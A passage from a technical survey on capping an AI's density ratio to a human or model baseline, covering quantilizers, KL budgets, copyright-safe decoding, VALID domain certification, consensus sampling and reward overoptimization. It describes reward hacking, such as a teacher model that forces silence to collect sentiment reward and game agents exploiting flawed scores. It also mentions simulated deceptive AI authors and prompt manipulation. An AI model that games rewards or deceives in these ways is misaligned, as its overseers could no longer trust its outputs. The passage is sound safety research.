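The theorem is about KL divergence, but its proof shows the stronger result that the reward maximizer's probability of any sequence of actions is less than 2^Δ times the learner's. A strict cap of 2^Δ or more on this ratio, applied to the AI's entire future behaviour, therefore permits the same switch.

A smaller cap M still permits it some of the time. The AI can become a reward maximizer with a probability of M/2^Δ and otherwise behave as the learner predicts. The table compares a cap of e^10, or about 22,000, with a KL budget of 10 nats. It gives the probability of switching that the proof shows to be possible:

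| Length of the extra code | Strict cap of e^10 | KL budget of 10 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 2.1% | 76% |
| 800 bits (100 characters) | less than 1 in 10^236 | 1.8% |

The true probabilities could be higher because other programs may predict a similar switch. But code that describes a reward and a search procedure probably takes at least hundreds of bits, and at that length the theorem is a serious problem for a KL budget but not for a strict cap.

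This protection requires one cap for the AI's whole existence. If the cap applies to each reply separately, the AI can reach the switch gradually. For example, a program might predict that pharmacists will start to choose replies from a particular 1% of their usual range, and will later maximize reward. An AI with a cap of 100 per reply can choose only replies from that 1%. The learner treats these replies as evidence about pharmacists, so each one can multiply the program's weight by up to 100. A program with a starting weight of 2^−800 could dominate the learner's predictions after about 120 replies.

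### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument on a language model, Mixtral. An AI played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. After each of the student's replies, a small classifier rated how positive it sounded, and the teacher received that rating as a reward from 0 to 1. Mixtral was also the teacher's reference model. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

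A fixed penalty per token proved hard to tune, so Cohen and colleagues built the teacher's network to stay within a KL budget for the whole conversation. They ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, then discarded one of the four because its teacher earned much less reward than the others.

The teachers drifted towards saying nothing. When the student also said nothing, the classifier scored the empty reply as neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5. Empty replies are short, so many of these rewards fit into one conversation. The teacher with 20 nats also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. The teacher with 10 nats used almost all of them trying to force silence, but could not do so reliably.

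Most of the divergence from Mixtral came from the first few replies. After several empty turns, Mixtral predicts more of them, so continuing adds almost no divergence. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversation and kept the limit on total divergence the same, the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a limit of 10 nats and rose with 20. A low average divergence per token therefore doesn't indicate that an AI is behaving like its reference model.

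GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The percentages show how often it favoured the teacher named first:

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against plain Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against plain Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the AI teacher was more than 10 nats from real teachers while staying within 10 nats of Mixtral. But nobody measured how real teachers behave, and Mixtral was trained on web text, which may include scripts and worksheets with blank lines after a speaker's name, so the silence could resemble text people write even if teachers don't behave that way.

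The experiment supports the claim that an AI can redirect its reference model towards a simple behaviour with little KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't confirm the whole theory, because both the model and the training were too weak. They did not verify that the best-rewarded behaviour is generally simple. They also concede that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic, but argue that the failure of such a careful reasoner is a warning about real systems as they become more careful.

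### Simulated authors who are not human

A language model predicts what a text's likely authors would write, and some of them may not be human. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn applies this to a model prompted to write as a very capable biologist. Selecting the best of many samples favours increasingly unlikely authors, such as a biologist more brilliant than any alive, and could also favour a deceptive AI pretending to be a human biologist. The pharmacist who turns into a reward maximizer at the billionth question is another such author.

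A cap relative to the model limits this danger but doesn't tie it to human behaviour. If one sample in a million comes from a simulated deceptive AI, best-of-100 returns such a text at most one time in 10,000. The proof depends only on the text, so an imaginary author does no extra harm by writing what a human biologist would have written. The extra harm would come from texts that no biologist would write, such as a protocol with a carefully hidden flaw. Reviewers may not recognize these texts, so sampling might not reveal how common they are. Jermyn offers no measurements, and his worry is still a conjecture about what models contain.

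One commenter suggested raising the model's abilities gradually by adding selected outputs to its training data, so that its imitation of a good biologist improves over time. Jermyn replied that gradual changes could still lead from an ordinary human to a very dangerous model. The density ratio relative to the original model would also compound with each round of selection and training.

### An imitator that asks for help

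Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference model with a more cautious kind of imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had designed. It keeps several plausible models of the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person to act. Here is an example with three models of how a pharmacist would reply:

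| Reply | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take it with food" | 60% | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| "Ask your doctor first" | 39% | 45% | 45% | 39% |
| "Double the dose" | 1% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Asks the pharmacist | – | – | – | 11% |

The models' overlap is the total probability on which they agree, here 89%. If any one of the models is exactly right, the imitator never gives a reply more probability than the pharmacist does, so R/H is at most 1. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that an AI within a given KL limit of the imitator is also within that limit of the person. By the same inequality, an AI that never exceeds M times the imitator's probability never exceeds M times the pharmacist's. If the pharmacist writes the reply whenever the AI sends none, the combined ratio for a single reply is at most M + 1.

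The imitator ranks the models by weight and treats a model as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those above it. If the correct model starts with weight w, it stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. If w is one in a million and α is one in 100 million, this probability is at least 99%. A smaller α is safer but keeps more models, so their predictions differ more and the imitator asks more often.

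Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the questions become rarer. The cubed probabilities of asking at each step, summed over infinite time, have a finite expected total. The imitator may still never stop asking. A probability that falls as one over the square root of the number of steps satisfies the theorem, yet leads to about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and 20,000 in the first 100 million. The theorem's upper bound on the expected total is also very loose, exceeding 10^31 for the values of w and α above.

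Results were much better in a toy example, where a simulated travel agent chose restaurants for three clients who would leave if the choices stopped matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million models of the agent, one of them correct. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it queried the agent an average of 487 times, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client left.

For long sequences, the guarantee is weaker than a fixed multiple, because each time the person may step in, the combined probability of an action can exceed the person's own by a factor of one plus the probability that the imitator asks for help, and these factors compound. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that events which are extremely unlikely under the person remain unlikely under the imitator, but their limit on such an event's probability shrinks only with the cube of a logarithm as the event becomes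 rarer. The result also requires that the world respond to an action the same way whoever takes it.

Nobody can yet build this imitator for language. It would have to track the weight given to each model in a vast collection, one of which describes the person exactly, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept that this is often infeasible. Setting α also requires estimating the starting weight of the unknown correct model. Even a perfect version would sometimes need a person available, and Cohen and colleagues expect that staying close to human behaviour could limit how far an AI surpasses people.

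A handful of separately trained models could stand in for the plausible set. Cohen and colleagues call this a possible step in the right direction, but are reluctant to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities. Izzo's measurements support that caution. He compared models of the same size trained on the same text with different random starting points and data orders, and found that at the larger sizes the models were closer to one another than to the distribution of the text. Taking the lowest probability across such models removes the errors that differ between them but leaves the errors they share.

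## Tests of systems that enforce a ratio cap

Researchers first built ratio caps into language-model systems to stop them from reproducing copyrighted text. Later systems use caps to keep a chatbot on its subject or to limit the influence of an untrustworthy model. All of these systems use trained models, not human writers, as the reference.

### Near access-freeness

A language model sometimes repeats passages of its training text word for word, and a user who publishes such a passage may infringe copyright without knowing it. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) proposed comparing the model with a "safe" model trained without access to a given copyrighted work. They call a model k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every protected work, its probability of producing any given text is at most 2^k times that of the safe model for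 that work. This is a ratio cap with M = 2^k. If the harm function is 1 for texts that are too similar to the work and 0 for all others, the two-line proof shows that the model's probability of copying is at most M times the safe model's.

A model that has never seen a novel could reproduce a page of it only by chance, and the probability of that falls exponentially with the length of the passage. Because this baseline is so small, a cap of a trillion can still prevent copying, though it would be useless against a dosing error that one pharmacist in a million makes.

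Training a separate safe model for every protected work would be far too expensive. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data in two so that each work appears in only one half, and train a model on each half. For any work, at least one of the two models has then never seen it. The combined system gives each text the smaller of the two models' probabilities, Q1 and Q2, rescaled so that the total is one:

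A(y | x) = min(Q1(y | x), Q2(y | x)) / Z(x)

The constant Z(x) is the overlap between the two models, so the combined system's density ratio to either model is at most 1/Z(x). Suppose half of each model's replies recite a work from its own half of the data, and the models are otherwise identical. Their overlap is then 50%, so the cap is 2, and the combined system never recites either work.

Nobody can sum the smaller probabilities over all possible texts, so Vyas and colleagues also describe a rejection sampler, CP-k. It draws a text from any model, including one trained on all the data. If the text's probability under that model is more than 2^k times its probability under either safe model, the sampler discards it and draws again. Discarding some texts makes the others more likely, so if a fraction ν of texts pass, the cap on the ratio is actually 2^k / ν. With k = 5 and half of the texts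 passing, the cap is 64.

Vyas and colleagues tested the sampler on a generator of small images. The training set contained many copies of two pictures that stood in for protected works. With k = 500, the sampler rejected 3.5% of the generator's images, and none of 2,000 images from the filtered system reproduced either picture. A cap of about 2^501 still tightly limits exact copying, because they estimate that a model that had never seen a picture would generate an exact copy with a probability of around 2^−7680. Near-copies are more likely, and the estimate doesn't cover them.

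For text, Vyas and colleagues trained pairs of models on separate parts of C4 and combined their predictions token by token. Combining them slightly improved prediction. With 350 million parameters per model, the logarithm of the cap on each token averaged 7% of the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the next token is. If the same proportion held for a whole passage, a passage with a probability of 1 in 10^100 under the safe model could have a probability of at most 1 in 10^93 under the combined system. Vyas and colleagues call this kind of extrapolation crude, and the experiment didn't measure how much protected text the system copied.

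### Copying within the cap

Aloni Cohen's *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a near access-free model can still let users copy protected works verbatim, for example by asking many questions. Suppose the safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin flip, 0 or 1. Under a cap of 2, another model can always answer prompt i with the i-th binary digit of a novel. No single answer resembles the novel, but a user can recover all of it by asking for each digit in turn. Cohen shows that this works even for caps very close to 1, though it takes more questions.

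The other way exploits the rescaling by Z. Copyright protects the wording of a work but not its ideas, so a user may describe a novel's plot in a prompt. A training method could store each work with a summary of its ideas and output the work whenever a prompt matches the summary. After the split, the model trained on the novel outputs it with certainty, while the other model, which was not trained on it, gives that exact text a probability of, say, 10^−300. The smaller of the two probabilities is then zero for every text except the novel, so rescaling raises the novel's probability to 100%.

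The theorem of Vyas and colleagues still holds in this example because their cap depends on the prompt, and for this prompt it is 10^300. CP-k does little better, since it may draw forever without finding a text that passes. Both versions have this trouble because they must produce an answer even when the reference models have almost nothing in common.

Aloni Cohen designed these models to fail, and accepts that near access-freeness may protect users in many natural settings. The paper's alternative, clean-room protection, compares whole sessions instead of single replies, so a user can no longer get around the guarantee by asking many questions. If a user would copy a work with probability at most β when using a model trained without it, clean-room protection requires that the same user copy it with probability at most κ when using the real model.

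Differential privacy, a training method that uses random noise to limit the influence of any single document, provides this protection if no protected expression appears in more than one document. With a privacy parameter ε and N protected works, κ is about e^ε · N · β, which is about 30 million times β for ε = 5 and 200,000 works. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could keep β to one in a million or one in a billion. Even at one in a billion, the ceiling is about 3%, and Cohen regards the result as mostly of theoretical interest.

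### Mixing two models token by token

CP-Fuse is a practical successor to near access-freeness, but it does not enforce the strict cap. In *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024) also train two models on separate sets of protected works. At each token, CP-Fuse mixes the two models' predictions with weights that depend on the text so far. If that text is much more likely under one model than the other, the first model's weight falls, sometimes to zero. This keeps the text about equally likely under both models. A memorized passage is likely under only one of them, so the system soon stops reproducing it.

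To test this, Abad and colleagues trained each model for 50 passes over its own 3,000 examples, until it reproduced them verbatim. The table covers the 5% of outputs with the longest exact matches to the first model's training examples, and gives the average length of those matches in characters. The fixed mixture weights both models equally at every token, as in the token-level method of Vyas and colleagues.

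| Type of text | Model that memorized it | Fixed mixture | CP-Fuse | Model that never saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 1,470 | 273 | 70 | 43 |
| Mathematical abstracts | 1,398 | 342 | 56 | 42 |
| Stories | 1,316 | 37 | 28 | 26 |

CP-Fuse's overlap is close to the level in the last column, which shows how much occurs without any copying. The fixed mixture does much worse on code and abstracts because it does not account for which model has dominated the text so far, so small preferences for one model can add up to a long quotation.

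The fused system solved about as many programming problems as the separate models, for example 47% against 43% on one benchmark, and its stories scored the same for fluency. But so much repetition had damaged both separate models, and the stories scored only 2.2 out of 5. The test shows that fusion did no further damage, but it doesn't show whether fusion preserves the quality of a good model.

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) tested a more realistic pairing in *Anchored Decoding*. They trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model only on openly licensed text and paired it with the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, which has memorized parts of well-known novels. The user sets a budget for the total KL divergence from the small model over the whole text. At each token, the system follows the large model as far as the budget allows and carries any unused budget forward. Because copying usually began near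 the start of an output, the system starts with a negative balance if the prompt looks memorized, and it relies on the small model until the balance returns to zero.

He and colleagues measured copying on excerpts from 16 protected novels. They compared methods at settings that removed at least 75% of the large model's extra copying relative to the small model. They measured factual accuracy as the share of claims in generated biographies that web searches supported.

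| System | Supported claims | Fluency out of 5 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 9% | 3.0 | – |
| CP-Fuse | 20% | 3.2 | 1.3 times |
| Anchored Decoding | 53% | 4.0 | 1.1 times |

This comparison is somewhat unfair to CP-Fuse, which is meant for two models of similar quality. The result for Anchored Decoding is still encouraging, because a reference model that is nearly useless on its own can limit a strong model's copying without making the strong model nearly useless too.

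A KL budget protects poorly against rare harmful texts, so He and colleagues also tested a version that limits the largest density ratio. It gave a better trade-off between copying and fluency than the KL version but lost more factual accuracy. Both versions used generous budgets, the smallest of which was 0.1 per token, or 20 for a 200-token text. Enforced as a strict cap, a budget of 20 would let the density ratio reach about a million if the unit is bits, or about 500 million if it is nats.

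A tight cap restricts what the AI can reliably say when the reference model is weak. If the reference model would give a politician's correct birth year only 1% of the time, stating it reliably requires raising its probability by a factor of about 100, and these factors multiply across the dozens of such facts in a biography. A designer who wants a small cap therefore needs a reference model that is already likely to produce most of what the AI should say.

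### VALID

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, use a weak reference model for a different purpose. Their system, VALID, keeps a specialized chatbot on its subject even when users try to trick it into discussing something else. It works as follows:

1. A capable general model, L, writes a reply y to the prompt x.
2. A small guide model, G, trained only on text from the chosen domain, computes the probability of y without seeing the prompt.
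3. If L(y | x) / G(y) is at most 2^(kN), where N is the number of tokens in y and k is a threshold that the operator sets, the system returns y.
4. Otherwise L writes another reply. After T failed attempts, the system abstains.

The threshold grows with length because token ratios multiply. Suppose L gives each token of its replies a probability of 0.1, while G gives 0.05 to tokens of on-topic replies and 0.01 to tokens of off-topic ones. The ratio is then 2^N for on-topic replies and 10^N for off-topic replies. A fixed threshold of 1,000 would reject an on-topic reply of ten tokens, whose ratio is 1,024, and accept an off-topic reply of three tokens, whose ratio is 1,000. A threshold of 4^N, which corresponds to k = 2, separates on-topic from off-topic replies at every length.

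The certificate takes only a few steps to derive. In any one attempt, L writes y with probability L(y | x). If y fails the check, the system never returns it. If y passes, then L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y). There are at most T attempts, so the probability V(y | x) that VALID returns y satisfies

V(y | x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y)

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side of the bound, so it holds for every prompt, including any trick invented after the system is deployed. Few other defences against manipulated prompts come with such a guarantee.

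In the main experiment, L had 8 billion parameters and G had 184 million. Emde and colleagues trained G on PubMedQA, a collection of about 200,000 medical questions and answers, and on L's own replies to those questions. The off-topic texts were answers to general-knowledge questions on subjects such as geography. With k set so that VALID rejected 10% of good medical answers, 95% of the off-topic texts had a ceiling below one in ten billion. Tests with Shakespeare's plays or computing news as the permitted domain gave similar results.

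With a lower ceiling, VALID rejects more good answers. Emde and colleagues measured this on PubMedQA's test questions, setting k low enough to keep every off-topic test text under a chosen ceiling. They counted a question as correct only if L chose the right option and VALID accepted the written answer supplied with the question in a single attempt.

| Ceiling on each off-topic test text | Score |
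|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10^−5 | 66.7% |
| 10^−10 | 47.7% |

The scores measure how often VALID would block a good answer that already exists. L's own answers might pass more or less often. Allowing more attempts would recover some of the loss and loosen the upper bound modestly, since ten attempts raise it only tenfold.

### What VALID's certificate leaves out

The ceiling applies to each text separately, but people can phrase the same bad advice in countless ways. If a million phrasings each have a ceiling of 10^−5, their combined ceiling is 10, which is no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list every forbidden text or add up the ceilings, so they report the highest ceiling in a sample.

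In one example, an operator handles ten requests a second, or about 315 million a year, and can tolerate one off-topic reply a year. The recommended ceiling on the probability of any particular off-topic text is about 10^−9, so each such text would appear at most about once in three years. But if there are 1,000 such texts, the certificate allows 315 appearances a year in total.

For replies of N tokens, the two-line proof does limit the total probability of a forbidden text to at most T · 2^(kN) times the probability that the guide model writes one. But the medical and off-topic texts separated best at k = 5.35, which allows a factor of about 41 per token, or more than 10^80 for a reply of 50 tokens. A single long text can easily have a probability below 10^-80 under the guide model, but a whole class of harmful replies almost never does, so VALID gives no useful limit on expected harm.

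Hiding the prompt from the guide model protects it from manipulation, but VALID then evaluates replies out of context. In one of Emde and colleagues' examples, a tax chatbot could answer a question about showering with "Once a year". They suggest training L to repeat the subject of the question in its reply.

Harmful answers within the permitted subject are a more serious gap for a system like the pharmacy AI. A small guide model can rarely distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, such as "take both tablets" and "never take both tablets". Emde and colleagues accept that VALID probably can't align a model and can only keep it from answering on other subjects.

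### Consensus sampling

Unlike these systems, consensus sampling does not need a reference model that the designer has reason to trust. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) assume that at least s of k models are safe, but that nobody knows which. The others may be faulty or controlled by an attacker.

In each round, the system picks one of the k models at random and generates a text with it. Each of the k models then computes its probability of generating that text. The system returns the text with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these values divided by the average of all k. If it has returned nothing after R rounds, it abstains.

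Here is an example with three models, two of them safe:

| Reply | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Drawn in a round | Accepted if drawn | Returned in a round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take it with food" | 60% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| "Ask your doctor first" | 39% | 49% | 0% | 29.3% | 66.5% | 19.5% |
| "Double the dose" | 1% | 1% | 90% | 30.7% | 3.3% | 1% |

A system that picked a model at random and sent whatever it wrote would tell patients to double the dose 31% of the time. Consensus sampling returns that advice in 1% of rounds, which is how often the safe models would give it.

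The proof follows the columns of the table. The chance of drawing a text in a given round is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying by the acceptance probability cancels that average and leaves the average of the s lowest. This cannot exceed the average over any particular group of s models, because no group of that size can have a lower average than the s lowest figures. Over R rounds, the chance of returning the text is at most R times as large. So for every group S of s models, with Q_i for the probabilities that model i gives,

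A(y | x) ≤ R · (1/s) · Σ Q_i(y | x), summed over the models i in S

The system's risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, which follows from summing over all harmful texts and choosing the safest group. In the terms used for human baselines, R is the ratio cap and the base distribution is an equal mixture of the s safest models. Unlike VALID's certificate, this bound covers any set of harmful texts, however large, without requiring a description of the set.

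In an equivalent description, also from Kalai and colleagues, the safe models write R drafts, and the remaining models can influence only which draft the system returns or whether it abstains. This is best-of-R sampling with an adversarial judge. The adversary's influence is at most log2(R + 1) bits per reply, but it accumulates if the adversary can act over many replies.

### Abstention and overlap

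Let Z be the chance that a single round returns something, which is the average of the s lowest probabilities summed over all texts. The rounds are independent, so the system abstains with probability

(1 − Z)^R

In the example, Z is 50.5%. With five rounds, the system abstains 3% of the time and recommends doubling the dose 1.9% of the time, well under the ceiling of 5%. More rounds mean fewer abstentions and a higher ceiling. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method can lower either the abstention rate or the ceiling without raising the other.

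If more than half of the models are safe, Z is at least the safe models' overlap divided by s. With two safe models out of three and an overlap of 20%, each round succeeds at least 10% of the time. The system abstains at most 35% of the time with ten rounds and at most 1% with 44. A multiple of 44 is far smaller than any multiple the copyright systems or VALID achieve for a long text.

But the overlap may be tiny for long texts. Two good models can give equally sound advice in different words, and their overlap shrinks with each choice of word. If the safe models' overlap is one in a million, a hostile third model can hold Z to half of that by giving zero probability to everything the safe models would write. The system would then need about 1.4 million rounds to answer half the time, and the multiple would also be 1.4 million.

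Kalai and colleagues regard the need for overlap between models as a central limitation of consensus sampling. They note that overlap may shrink exponentially with output length in models not designed to agree, but expect it to be larger for constrained outputs such as yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas. A pharmacy could use consensus sampling to decide whether two drugs are safe together and then choose a prewritten explanation, but it couldn't expect three independent chatbots to agree on the wording of a letter.

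The guarantee also depends on how safe the safe models are. An attacker who plants a secret trigger in one model gains little, because the trigger would have to work in more than k − s of them. But some manipulated prompts work on models from many developers. On such a prompt, no group of s models is safe, so the bound is high. Errors that all the models share get through for the same reason.

### Tests of consensus sampling

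The experiments check that the mechanism behaves as the theory predicts. The first used strings of 64 random bits as texts. Two ordinary sources produced them with slightly different frequencies, and a third source hid a message of 1 to 16 bits in its strings. Kalai and colleagues ran 20,000 trials for each combination of message length and number of rounds. Consensus sampling suppressed strings with longer hidden messages more strongly, and extra rounds reduced abstention. A one-bit message got through about half the time, which is the same as the safe baseline because half of all ordinary strings match such a message by chance.

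The second experiment used an image generator with 30 prompts. Two sources were ordinary, and the third produced normal-looking pictures with a hidden number. Inspecting a picture doesn't reveal the number, but the ordinary sources' probabilities show that it is there, because those sources would almost never produce that exact picture.

| Method | Abstained | Returned a picture with a hidden number |
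|---|---|---|
| Random source | 0% | 33% |
| Consensus sampling, 1 round | 37% | 0% |
| 2 rounds | 23% | 0% |
| 3 rounds | 10% | 0% |
| 4 rounds | 0% | 0% |

With only 30 prompts, zero failures is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 12%. The setting was also unusually favourable, because both ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the third source gave all its probability to a single picture for each prompt. Here Z is one half, and the formula predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, which fit the observed rates given the small sample. Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check, and it does not show how often independently trained models would agree on a long text.

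### Answering without agreement

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, a variant that never abstains. It runs the same R rounds but keeps the rejected drafts. If every round fails, it takes up to s of the drafts that came closest to acceptance. It scores each draft by adding up the n − s highest probabilities that the n models gave that draft, and returns the one with the largest sum.

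This adds a term to the bound on risk:

R · (average risk of s safe models) + (1 − Z)^R · ρ

where ρ is the probability that the fallback returns something harmful. The paper argues that the second term becomes negligible as R grows. That is true only if R is large compared with 1/Z. If Z is one in a million and R is 100, the fallback writes 99.99% of the replies, and the guarantee says almost nothing about them.

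The fallback can also favour an attacker. With R = 2, two identical safe models and a third that always sends the same harmful text, ordinary consensus sampling abstains 25% of the time and almost never sends the harmful text. In eight out of nine of the cases where it would abstain, at least one of the two rejected drafts is the harmful text. The new version then sends that text, because the third model gives it a probability of 100% and so it has the largest sum. This happens in about 22% of replies.

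In the paper's experiments, the safe models' probabilities came from real language models, and the unsafe models' probabilities came from simulated attackers. The share of all requests answered by a safe model rose from 12.56% with consensus sampling to 77.42% with the new version, and abstention fell from 75.75% to zero. These figures imply that the share answered by an unsafe model rose from about 12% to about 23%. Someone who needs an answer every time would prefer the new version, since a larger fraction of its answers come from safe models. Consensus sampling is better where a harmful reply is much worse than none, as in a pharmacy.

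Rescaling can undo a cap, as a forced answer can. In Conformal Policy Control, Prinster and colleagues clip the density ratio of a new policy to a safe policy at a limit β, then rescale the new policy's probabilities to sum to one. Suppose the new policy takes only actions that have a total probability of 1 in 10,000 under the safe policy. Clipping at 100 leaves a total probability of 1%, and rescaling restores it to 100%, so the actual ratio is 10,000. Their method's safety therefore depends on choosing β based on the estimated harm of the rescaled policy.

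### The systems compared

The table gives the limit each system places on a single reply. Only consensus sampling combines a small multiple with a guarantee for every set of harmful texts, and it does so by declining to answer when the models disagree.

| System | Reference | Limit | What it guarantees | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-k | Two models trained on separate halves of the data | 2^k / ν | Copying is at most this multiple of the safe model's | Rejected 3.5% of images |
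| CP-Fuse | Two models trained on separate protected works | No fixed cap | Text stays about equally likely under both models, on average | Little loss compared with overtrained models; 1.3 times slower with a 70-billion-parameter model |
| Anchored Decoding | Small model trained on openly licensed text | KL budget, or a strict cap in one version | Whole text stays within the budget | 1.1 times slower |
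| VALID | Small domain model that ignores the prompt | T · 2^(kN) | Ceiling on each single text, for every prompt | PubMedQA score falls from 73.4% to 66.7% or 47.7% |
| Consensus sampling | Mixture of the s safest models | R | Risk is at most R times theirs, for any set of harmful texts | Abstained on 0–37% of image prompts |
| Reliable Consensus Sampling | Mixture of s safe models | R, except in the fallback | As above, plus (1 − Z)^R · ρ | Unsafe models answered 23% of requests, against 12% |
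| Conformal Policy Control | Earlier policy with a safe record | β, before rescaling | Estimated harm stays within the user's tolerance | Needs a record of past harms |

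## Measurements of the usefulness lost

VALID loses benchmark points by rejecting good answers it already has. A quantilizer loses usefulness when good answers are rare in the base distribution, because the cap stops the AI from giving them often enough. This loss depends on how rare the good answers are and how well the system can recognize them.

### The price of a rare good answer

If one human reply in K is good enough for some purpose, an AI under a cap of M can give such replies at most M/K of the time. To give them reliably, it needs a cap of K, which raises the ceiling on expected harm to K times the human baseline. With K = 1,000 and the pharmacists' baseline of one incident per million replies, the ceiling is one incident per thousand replies.

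Finding a good reply by sampling also takes about K drafts. With K drafts, at least one is good 63% of the time, and with 3K drafts, this rises to 95%. The extra drafts need not loosen the cap. A system that picks at random among the drafts that clear a quality bar stays within a cap of K, provided that one human reply in K actually clears that bar.

This is log2(K) bits of selection. The table is based on the assumptions that usefulness is normally distributed over human replies and that a quantilizer ranks those replies perfectly.

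| Cap | Bits of selection | Average usefulness, in standard deviations above the human average | Ceiling on incidents per million replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.75 | 10 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.67 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.37 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 3.96 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 4.95 | no limit |

The first factor of ten buys 1.75 standard deviations. Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 buys less than that and gives up the whole guarantee.

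### Carey's three games

The three games on which Carey tested quantilizers had these scores and aims:

| Game | Score the system saw | True aim | What the optimizer did | Human runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill | 901 |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Average forward lean | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
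| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Points without trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball there | 380 |

For each game, Carey kept the highest-scoring half, quarter, tenth or hundredth of the human runs and trained a neural network to imitate them. Hopper was the only game in which a quantilizer clearly beat both plain imitation and the optimizer. There, imitating the best hundredth worked well because the human runs with the most forward lean tended to be better. Milder selection brought no substantial gain, and in the other two games the quantilizers beat the optimizers but did somewhat worse than plain imitation.

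The theory had predicted the opposite pattern. Taylor's guarantee applies only to Video Pinball, because only that game has an upper limit on the hidden part of the reward. A shortage of data may be one reason for the mismatch, since the best 1% of runs amounts to 38 in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. The networks also only approximated the selected runs, and their density ratios were not capped. The games therefore show that selecting human behaviour can avoid the worst effects of a bad score, but they provide little evidence of how much usefulness is lost under a strict cap.

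### Selection with a flawed scorer

On language models, researchers have measured best-of-n with scorers that make mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model stand in for human judgement. They used its verdicts to train smaller reward models, then picked the best of up to 60,000 texts by the smaller models' scores. The true score first rose with n and then fell. For best-of-n, it followed the curve

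true gain = d · (α − β · d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, which is log(n) − (n − 1)/n, and α and β depend on the scorer. Larger scorers and more training data raised the peak.

According to this curve, the gain falls to zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak. If the best n is 100, best-of-n would do no better than a single draft once n reached about five million. So usefulness falls slowly at first beyond the best n, while the upper bound on harm keeps rising in proportion to n. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall in models trained directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

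How many drafts are worth drawing depends on how much the scorer has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit for a simplified case in which the true rewards of texts are independent and normally distributed. If the scorer has learned from C comparisons between pairs of texts, and each prompt makes a fraction p of all texts relevant, then

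true gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(KL budget, log(1 + 2pC)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward. A cap of M keeps the KL divergence within log(M), so the limit stops rising once M exceeds 1 + 2pC. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, that happens at a cap of about 6,000. A designer who loosens the cap further accepts a higher ceiling on harm for no increase in the possible gain. In real systems a comparison also tells the scorer something about similar texts, which the simplified case leaves out.

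Aouad and colleagues then trained scorers on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 replies each. The highest true reward grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, in line with the theorem. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well in most tests, so the exact shape is uncertain, but both curves flatten quickly.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, connect the number of drafts to the density ratio directly. They compare best-of-n with an ideal policy whose density ratio to the base model never exceeds some number K. Leaving out constant factors, best-of-n falls short of the ideal by at most

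R · exp(−n/K) + √(n · e²)

where R is the highest possible reward and e² is the scorer's average squared error on the base model's texts. The first term is the risk of not finding a good text, and it becomes small once n is a few times K. The second is the cost of trusting the scorer, and it grows with n. Huang and colleagues prove that on some tasks best-of-n really does lose this much.

They also propose a remedy that suits a system with a capped density ratio. It draws texts as before but accepts each with a probability that depends on its reward and penalizes chi-squared divergence. This keeps the density ratio below about R/b, where R is the maximum reward and b is the weight of the penalty. With rewards from 0 to 1 and b = 0.01, the cap is around 100. Drawing more texts makes the system more likely to find one it can accept, without raising the cap. The table gives the percentage lift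 in accuracy over a single draw for one small model, Phi-3-Mini, with up to 8,192 draws.

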